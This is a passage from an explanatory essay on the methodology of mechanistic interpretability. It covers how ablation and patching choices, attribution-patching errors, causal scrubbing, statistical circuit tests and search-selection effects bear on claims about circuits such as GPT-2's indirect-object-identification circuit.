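A positive value would suggest that early layers specialise in mathematics. The value was positive in all five models they tested. They then divided the target tokens (those the model has to predict) into whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words and content words, and repeated the calculation in three of the models.

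| Targets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, in the proportions found in Wikitext | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Whitespace makes up 8 to 10 percent of the target tokens in GSM8K and under 3 percent in Wikitext. It was the only token type with a positive effect, and removing it reversed the result in all three models. Giving both texts Wikitext's mix of tokens reversed the result in two models, but not in Gemma, where the whitespace effect was so large that even a 2.7 percent share outweighed the effects of all other tokens.

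The positive effect came from disturbing the late layers, not from damage to the early ones. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91 percent of positions in GSM8K, whatever the right token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace there from about 2 percent to between 79 and 95 percent. The late layers seemed less important for mathematics because these correctly predicted spaces counted toward the score on GSM8K.

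A small effect on content words, from +0.009 to +0.015 in five models, remained in a version of the experiment that used resampled activations and ordinary next-token prediction. The intact models predicted more content words correctly in GSM8K than in Wikitext, so they had more correct predictions to lose. When Li and colleagues separated the words that the intact model got right from those it got wrong, and gave the two groups the same weights in both texts, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in every model.

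That last control may remove too much. If early layers are part of why a model predicts mathematical text well, adjusting for how well it predicts would hide their contribution. When Li and colleagues instead adjusted only for properties of the input, such as whether a token was a repeat, a smaller positive effect remained. Their results therefore leave open whether early layers have a special role in mathematics, but the original average was not evidence for one.

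IOI experiments largely avoid this problem because the right answer is always a name. Studies that measure an ablation's effect on ordinary text are more prone to it because they average over names, commas, spaces and line breaks.

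## How the network is divided and the effects are estimated

Assumption A7 is that the pieces a researcher ablates are the pieces the circuit hypothesis describes, and that the measured effects are close to the true ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesized which heads make up the IOI circuit, which heads pass information to which others, and at which words, so an experiment that removes whole heads tests a coarser claim. The measured effects can also be wrong, because they come from a sample of prompts and often from a fast approximation to patching.

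### Nodes, edges and paths

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous token head 4.11 copies information about the first "John" onto "went", where the induction heads use it. A researcher can ablate this head in three ways.

Node ablation replaces head 4.11's output in the residual stream, so every later component reads the altered stream. This includes the name movers, although the circuit has no connection from 4.11 to them.

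Edge ablation changes what one chosen component receives. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can alter the input of induction head 5.5 alone:

input to 5.5 = its ordinary input − output of 4.11 + replacement value

All other components still receive the original output of 4.11. However, the output of 5.5 changes, and that change reaches everything after it.

Path ablation follows a single chain, such as 4.11 → 5.5 → 8.6 → 9.9 → logits. The altered output of 5.5 goes only to 8.6, the altered output of 8.6 goes only to 9.9, and the rest of the network uses the original activations.

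GPT-2 small has a total of 156 heads and MLP layers. If each head counts as having one input, the network has 11,611 edges. In each layer, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or past it, which gives 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion, too many to test them all. The "path patching" that Wang and colleagues used is an edge ablation in these terms, except that they counted any MLP layers between two heads as part of the edge.

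Each kind of ablation can also cover all token positions or only some. Under the hypothesis, head 4.11 has a role only at "went". A position-specific test keeps the head's output at that token and replaces it at all the others. A test that doesn't distinguish between positions keeps the head's output everywhere, including any contribution that isn't part of the hypothesis.

### Six choices, seven studies

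Miller and colleagues describe a test of a circuit by six choices:

- granularity, which can be whole layers, heads, neurons or learned features
- the component to ablate, which can be a node, an edge or a path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction, noising or denoising
- the set of components to change, either the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

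| Subject of the study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean | All | Denoising | Circuit |
| Factual recall (Meng and colleagues) | Layers | Node | Clean | Specific | Denoising | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node to test, path to discover | Mean | Specific | Noising | Outside |
| ACDC search method | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Contrast | All | Noising | Outside |
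| Docstrings | Heads | Node | Clean | All to test, specific to discover | Denoising | Circuit |
| Completing a year with a later one | Heads, MLPs | Path | Contrast | All | Noising | Outside |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Contrast | Specific | Noising | Outside |

Miller and colleagues describe two of these studies differently elsewhere. They write in their text that the docstring study ablated everything outside the circuit, and in their forum post that the sports study used means. The seven combinations would still all differ with those corrections.

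Denoising a circuit can have a different effect from ablating everything outside it, though both may seem to leave clean activations only in the circuit. A denoised head sends its clean output to every later component, including along edges outside the circuit. Ablating all the outside edges on a clean prompt blocks those routes.

Miller and colleagues then varied the test in which the IOI circuit had scored 87 percent, meaning that 87 percent of the logit difference remained. They present most of the results as charts, so the table gives only the direction of the change for some of them.

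| Change to the original test | Score |
|---|---|
| None (nodes, means, specific positions) | 87% |
| Edges instead of nodes | Close to 150% |
| Resampled activations instead of means | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Positions ignored | Lower |
| Means taken over more sentences | Higher |
| A percentage for each prompt, then averaged | Substantially higher |
| Only sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary") | Higher than for the other order |

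The edge test at specific positions matches the hypothesis most closely, but it gives one of the worst fits. A score of 150 percent means that the edges outside the circuit reduce the logit difference on balance. The original test left many of these edges in place, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. This score is evidence that the list of edges is incomplete, but the heads could still have the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them.

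The effect of positions is also surprising, because a test that distinguishes between them ablates more of the network but gives a higher score. Some of the extra ablated activity had probably been lowering the logit difference. For the docstring circuit, however, distinguishing between positions lowered the score sharply, which suggests that the circuit's heads matter at positions the hypothesis leaves out.

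Averaging over about four sentences was enough to reproduce the 87 percent. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few sentences still carries traces of particular names and pushes the network towards wrong answers. If so, part of the missing 13 percent comes from a noisy replacement value.

They recommend testing a circuit at the level its authors used to define it, with edge ablation for a list of edges and position-specific ablation for a list of positions. That settles two of the six choices. The other four depend on the question being studied, because the ablation partly determines the task.

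### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much a lenient choice of unit can raise a score. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and used ACDC with resampled activations to find circuits in five Pythia models.

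An edge-level test keeps only the edges that ACDC selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use the source-level test. They applied both tests to the core, the set of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was 97 percent at source level and 12 percent at edge level.

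The gap was also large under zero ablation. In the three largest models, accuracy was 35 to 90 percent at source level and at most 0.5 percent at edge level. The low edge-level scores reflect damage from zeroing most of the network's edges as well as any fault in the circuits, since full circuits in the same models averaged 88 to 96 percent at edge level with resampled activations. A source-level score is reasonable evidence that certain components are enough for the task, but it can't support a claim about particular edges.

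The replacement value also affected whether the circuits seemed to specialise. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition and added them to the core. This raised accuracy in every condition, and slightly more in the one the edges came from. The table shows that extra gain in percentage points.

| Model | Resampled | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
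| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The extra gain was statistically significant in all five models when activations were replaced with resampled ones, but in none when they were replaced with means. It almost vanished under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the apparent specialisation results from resampling.

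The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the three largest models, almost nothing works under zero ablation, so no difference between conditions could appear. Under mean ablation, the extra gain in those models was larger than with resampling, but too variable to be significant. The clearest support comes from Pythia-160m, where the added edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 points under zero ablation, equally in all conditions. In discussing their second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that significance under one ablation but not another does not show that the two ablations have different effects, and the same caution applies here.

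Their broader finding, that the frequency bands share a mechanism, doesn't depend on this point. With resampled activations, the edges added for one condition helped the other conditions at least 81 percent as much as they helped that one.

### Whether the sampled prompts are enough

A circuit's average score can hide large differences between prompts. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found individual scores above 10,000 percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the model even on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

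The choice of prompts also affects which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt by actually patching it. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with a gradient-based approximation instead.

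An average can still be reliable with that much variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over n prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√n times the mean, or 5 percent of the mean for 100 prompts. But when a search applies a cutoff to the averages to choose which edges to keep, many edges may have effects close to the cutoff, and an error of 5 percent can move them in or out of the circuit.

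To see how much the lists vary, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit with each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either

Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share 72 edges. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. These higher values are odd, because new prompts should change an average at least as much as reshuffling the old ones does. Circuits may therefore vary less from sample to sample than the 0.56 suggests.

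Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap between some IOI circuits and a typical one was as low as 0.07. But those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence about the stability of circuits that work well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 resampled datasets, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, so it could miss a group of stable edges when the rest of the circuit changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pattern when they repeated each search on three fresh samples. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit performed as well on the other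 samples as on its own. Across all five models, 57 to 82 percent of the edges common to all conditions were found in every sample, compared with 1 to 2 percent of the edges specific to one condition. Circuits that overlap little can therefore still be good evidence about the edges that recur.

More prompts reduce sampling error, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that sampling error is a separate problem from several explanations fitting the results equally well.

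### The gradient shortcut

Real patching takes a separate run for each component on each prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt from one calculation of the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score M changes as each activation changes. If a component's activation is a and the replacement is a′, then

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

This assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from a to a′. The assumption fails badly when part of the network is saturated, meaning it is already so close to its maximum that a small change makes no difference.

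Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The weight is 0.993 on the clean prompt, where a is 5, and 0.5 on the contrast prompt, where a is 0, so patching lowers it by 0.493. Attribution patching estimates this fall from the slope at 5, which is only 0.0066. The estimate is 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033, about a fifteenth of the actual fall, and a researcher might dismiss the component as irrelevant. In the other direction, from 0 to 5, the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the estimated rise is 1.25. This is about two and a half times the actual rise, and it is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

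One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. In this example, five evenly spaced points give 0.494. EAP-IG applies it to edges, whereas EAP uses a single gradient. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that circuits from EAP-IG are more faithful than those from EAP, even though both contain mostly the same components as circuits found by real interventions.

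### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error from the curvature of the score. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives,

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

This takes one extra backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) per component. They found that the relevant curvature comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch and is almost uncorrelated with the component's own curvature. Corrections that use only the component's own curvature therefore miss most of the error.

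For example, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on IOI by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks seventh among all heads by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang divide the estimated error by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, and suggest treating values above 0.3 as a warning. Head 4.11 scores 1.32. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

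The attention example shows how the score can fail. For the change from 5 to 0, the score is about 2.5, high enough to show clearly that the estimate is unreliable, although the correction only raises the estimated fall from 0.033 to 0.115. For the change from 0 to 5, the score is zero because the curve has no curvature at 0, so the estimate of 1.25 wrongly appears reliable. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each gives 0.489 for the fall and 0.500 for the rise, both close to the true 0.493.

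The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
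| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too costly |

Correction works well on IOI in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patch moves the activation so far that a one-step correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where the contrast replaces a word with a random token, no method helps much. Integrated gradients gives the exact effect with enough steps, so an error of 40 percent after ten steps suggests that the score changes abruptly between the two activations.

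Large errors in the estimates do not always change the circuit. Ranking heads by attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 small still recovered 95 percent of the 20 heads that ranked highest by actual patching, and the corrected ranking recovered all 20.

Averaging over more prompts may not remove the errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign across prompts. They therefore used real patching on a few prompts to learn each component's typical error, then subtracted it from the estimates on other prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent. For a single prompt, they measured a sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the error by up to 26 percent compared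 with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Even if every edge is scored accurately, the resulting circuit may not work. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the four larger Pythia models, ACDC circuits had accuracies of 88 to 96 percent, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size had accuracies of 2 to 15 percent. They point out that EAP-IG scores each edge independently and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which can leave edges that don't form a path from input to output. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, so it accounts for some interactions between edges.

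## Formal tests, networks with known circuits, and repeated runs

Researchers have tried to deal with doubtful auxiliary assumptions by testing circuits more strictly and by checking the methods on networks whose workings they already know.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it provides little evidence about what the parts inside compute. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that covers both the parts outside the circuit and the computations inside it. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of computing steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The hypothesis implies which activations are interchangeable, and the test swaps them.

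In the toy example, a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C doesn't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not change the output. C's activation can come from any input.

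The full procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the current step and matters under the hypothesis, pick a random input on which that part should compute the same value as on the reference input. Work out the part's activation by repeating the procedure from there.
3. Take the activations of parts that supposedly don't matter from a random input.
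4. Measure the loss and average it over many draws.

The score compares this loss with the intact network's loss and with the loss when the labels are shuffled:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − loss after swaps) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

For IOI, under the hypothesis that head 9.9 outputs the indirect object's name, an experimenter could replace its output on a sentence where Mary is the indirect object with its output on any other such sentence. If the network also used other information in that output, the swaps would scramble that information and performance would fall.

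Redwood Research prefers resampled activations to zeros and means because researchers who say that a component doesn't matter are usually claiming that the network doesn't use the information the component carries about the particular input. The network may still rely on the activation having its usual size and spread, which a constant would change.

Chan and colleagues tested a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that two of its heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks the nesting. Adding details of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88 percent, and adding details for the third head instead gave 84 percent. With both sets of details, the score was 72 percent. In a two-layer model that continues repeated text, the standard account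 of induction heads scored 35 percent. The score rose to 86 percent after they revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added more routes for information.

These scores still depend on auxiliary assumptions. The network really produces each inserted activation, but a single run of the parentheses test can combine activations from 51 inputs, and that mixture may never occur naturally. Chan and colleagues attribute the missing 28 percent to errors in the hypothesis, but some of it could come from later layers processing the mixture poorly.

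The test also can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. In every IOI sentence, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the second clause. So the hypothesis that a head signals the repeated name allows the same swaps as the hypothesis that it signals the subject, and both get the same score.

The swaps can even make a false hypothesis score better. As in a faithfulness test, a hypothesis that leaves out the negative name movers can hide that it also leaves out some helpful heads. Swapping can also reduce noise. If two terms each have a variance of 1 and always move together, their sum has a variance of 4, but drawing the terms from different inputs lowers the variance of the sum to 2. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis where they would change the result most.

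Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that these negative results helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He thinks few people adopted the method partly because it correctly makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up. An author also admitted in the replies to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores.

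### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual requirements for a circuit into five statistical tests. In each test, the researcher rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40 to 60 percent of prompts | The circuit does not match the network |
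| Independence | Scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to the full network's scores | The rest of the network still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing this edge nearly always matters more than removing a random extra edge | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90 percent of random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |
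| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing at most 90 percent of random circuits | The circuit is unusually important |

For a good circuit, the equivalence, independence and minimality tests should not reject the null hypothesis, but the other two tests should. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and record the change. They repeat this thousands of times to estimate how large the change typically is when an irrelevant edge is removed.

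They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Replacement value | Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit outscored the network) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Zero | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Zero | pass | pass | pass |
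| Induction | Zero | fail (3%) | pass | pass |
| IOI | Contrast | fail (24%) | fail | fail |
| Completing a year with a later one | Contrast | fail (7%) | fail | fail |
| Docstring | Contrast | fail (10%) | fail | unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text classifies the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from random ones.

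The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Those for IOI and the year task were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the network's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the IOI circuit and half from the year-task circuit without making either less faithful.

The induction circuit came closest to the ideal, but it was the only circuit from a trained network that they tested with zeros, and it comes from a small two-layer model. Either difference could explain its better results. In another experiment, the replacement value did affect the results. With contrast activations, removing the whole network did less harm on IOI and the year task than removing only the circuit, but this did not happen with zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern when they ablated all of GPT-2 small's heads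 on IOI.

The equivalence test does not measure the size of the difference between the circuit's scores and the network's. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the network fails, while one that scores 2 above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the other half passes. The independence test can fail a good circuit, because common names might raise the scores both before and after the circuit is removed. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so an edge with a backup can look unnecessary.

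A circuit can also pass because there is too little data. Suppose a circuit does worse than the network on 8 of 10 prompts. The equivalence test gives p = 0.18, so the circuit passes. If it does worse on 80 of 100, p is far below 0.001 and it fails. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) points out more generally that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show equivalence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

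Confidence intervals show directly how much the data leave open. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines a score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, with each result Y between 0 and 1. For n independent samples fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes 738 samples.

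This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version widens the margin at 738 samples from 0.05 to about 0.11, but a more elaborate version needs 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the simplest one. These intervals account for sampling error, which is part of A7, but they can't correct a bias in the intervention, so they may put a narrow margin around an effect that is mostly spoofing.

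### Networks whose mechanism is known

A method's error rate is easier to measure when the right answer is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested ablation on a system whose design was known, an old microprocessor. They simulated it running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. The ablations correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors do. Some were essential for only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the design might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

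Transformers with known mechanisms usually come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a program written in a small language called RASP into a transformer's weights. The program shows which circuit an experiment should find, although Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. Liu and Chen's planted pathways also provide known mechanisms, with the advantage that they are inside ordinary language models.

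Networks compiled by Tracr are unusual in that they store each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a variable can interact with the rest of the network only if a later operation combines that variable with something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts. If no later operation does this, the effects of patching different variables add.

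This explains why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they checked from InterpBench, a collection of test networks with known circuits. In the other 30 programs, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

On most of these programs, then, noising and denoising give the same effect for every component. A benchmark built from them can't penalise a method for missing components whose effects depend on one another, such as the early heads that denoising misses in the IOI circuit. Failure on a compiled network is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success may not carry over to a language model. Networks that learn a known circuit through training are probably a better guide, and InterpBench also includes some of these.

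### Repeating the experiment with another replacement value

When nobody knows the mechanism, researchers can repeat an experiment with different auxiliary assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. Li and Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with circuits for six tasks in five language models. They asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning the same parts recur across prompts, and whether it is specific to its task.

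For each prompt, they selected the top 10 percent of parts by estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected on at least half of its prompts. They used two gradient-based search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and built circuits both from whole components (heads and MLP layers) and from single MLP neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
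|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but barely task-specific, while neuron circuits were task-specific but inconsistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, which suggests it has a general role.

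On most tasks, ablating random components of the same number and type did less damage than ablating the circuit, so this ordinary control would have supported the claim that the circuit performs the task. Ablating the circuit of an unrelated task is a better check because it also shows whether the chosen components are needed for nearly everything the model does.

Li and Subramani got nearly the same results when they used means instead of zeros as replacement values. For component circuits, the accuracy losses under the two values had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks. The losses were also similar in size, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. With EAP-IG, the circuit's average effect exceeded that of the random control by 0.56 of the original accuracy under zeros and 0.59 under means.

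This agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of constant produced the result. It doesn't test the search, because Li and Subramani ablated the same circuits both times. Circuits that different search methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The search method thus affected a circuit's membership more than the task did. One reason may be that Li and Subramani set up RelP to approximate denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages over the range between the two prompts.

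### Allowing for the search

A search through many components will find some that seem important by chance. Suppose none of a network's 384 heads has any effect, and each measurement is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will typically be about 3, while a randomly chosen head will average 0. The head with the largest effect would therefore look important when compared with random heads on the same data. Huang avoided this by testing the chosen heads on new examples.

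A selection-matched null handles the problem by repeating the whole search on data with scrambled labels. Li, Khargonekar and Shen used one in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026). They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the number of each symbol changed the model's preference between two unrelated answer words. They then searched for small sets of heads that carried this effect. Ablating the chosen sets, of 1 to 12 heads, removed 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 2 to 7 percent.

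To build the null distribution, they reran the search 99 times with randomised labels on the prompt pairs. This gave p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 reruns. They could run this test for only one of their four symbol orderings, because the other three reused the same prompts and left nothing to shuffle. Li, Khargonekar and Shen note that rejecting this null shows that the search found more than chance would produce, but not that the chosen heads are the only mechanism.

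Scrambling the labels can also change the search problem. Eftekharizadeh warns that scrambling changed which answer options the fit compared with each other, so the fits to real and scrambled labels did not have quite the same freedom.

The October study also repeated its interventions with eight replacement methods. The table gives the worst result for each order of the symbols. "Removal" is the share of the effect that ablation removed, and "recovery" is how closely patching reproduced the effect.

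| Order of symbols | Lowest removal | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All B first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All C first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had a substantial effect under every replacement method, so the claim that they influence the answer is fairly secure. The claim that they carry nearly all of the effect is less secure, because for each order at least one method fell short of the study's own standard of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

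### When agreement is informative

Suppose each of two tests would wrongly support a false hypothesis one time in five. If their errors are independent, both tests will support it only one time in 25. If a single flaw causes both errors, both tests will support it one time in five, and the second test adds nothing. Agreement between two tests is therefore stronger evidence when they depend on different assumptions.

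| Change between runs | Flaw that the change can reveal | Flaws that the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean instead of zero | Spoofing by one particular constant | Fragility, compensation by later components |
| Contrast activations instead of a constant | Harm from values the component never produces | Compensation, badly chosen units |
| Denoising instead of noising | Interaction with the rest of the network | An unsuitable contrast prompt or measure |
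| Another search method | A quirk in how one method ranks components | Bias in the ablation that tests the circuit |
| New prompts from the same template | Sampling error | Anything the template itself gets wrong |

All the runs may also share a programming error. Huang had to correct the code for ablating a head before running the main experiments. Repeating the experiment with ten replacement values would not have exposed the mistake, but writing a second implementation separately might have.

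### Stating the assumptions in the paper

Readers can judge whether two tests share a flaw only if they know what each one assumes. In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu called on interpretability researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the data. Economists already do this when they estimate causal effects. The practice hasn't ended their disputes, but it gives critics specific assumptions to challenge.

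Under the proposal, researchers would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them. For each assumption, they would run a test, show how the conclusions change if the assumption is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the claim if the main assumptions are false.

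Lin and Liu support this with an audit of ten well-known papers, which they chose deliberately rather than at random. A single coder found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A score such as faithfulness replaced stated assumptions in five papers and partly replaced them in three more.

For a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no paper with a dedicated section, which Lin and Liu call their most robust finding, but the coders couldn't tell from this material whether a paper had such a section. The evidence on that point comes from the ten-paper audit, which searched the main text.

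The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions 57 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to code, but an unclear coding scheme would also produce low agreement.

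Their treatment of the IOI study is partly unfair. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, though the circuit has 26, and fault the study for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. They also record no test that could have counted against the claim, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose an incomplete circuit and reported the failures they found.

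Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal requirements are premature. They reply that researchers may use any causal framework and need only state what their experiments already assume. The third is that the new sections could become boilerplate. They concede this and propose guidance to help reviewers tell real tests from empty checklists.

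The boilerplate objection is the hardest to answer because reviewers would have to make the same judgement that the two coders often disagreed on. A good template would help, but the one for activation patching lists only three assumptions: that the circuit includes every causal pathway, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that the measure captures the behaviour. A paper could follow this template fully without mentioning the replacement value, the contrast prompt or the size of the disturbance.

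## When a failed prediction counts against the circuit

When a prediction fails, the researcher has to give up either the circuit hypothesis or an assumption. Listing the assumptions helps identify possible errors, but it doesn't determine which one occurred. Duhem showed that logic alone can't decide what to give up, and later philosophers proposed ways to choose.

### Rules for blaming an assumption

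The philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that our statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes to others, including the laws of logic. A researcher determined to keep the name mover hypothesis could blame the replacement values, the other heads, the code or even arithmetic.

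Quine thought some of these choices were more reasonable than others. People tend to change their other beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses will give up the belief that there are brick houses there before giving up any physics. This preference doesn't help much with circuits, because a hypothesis about three attention heads and an assumption about the other 141 are about equally easy to give up.

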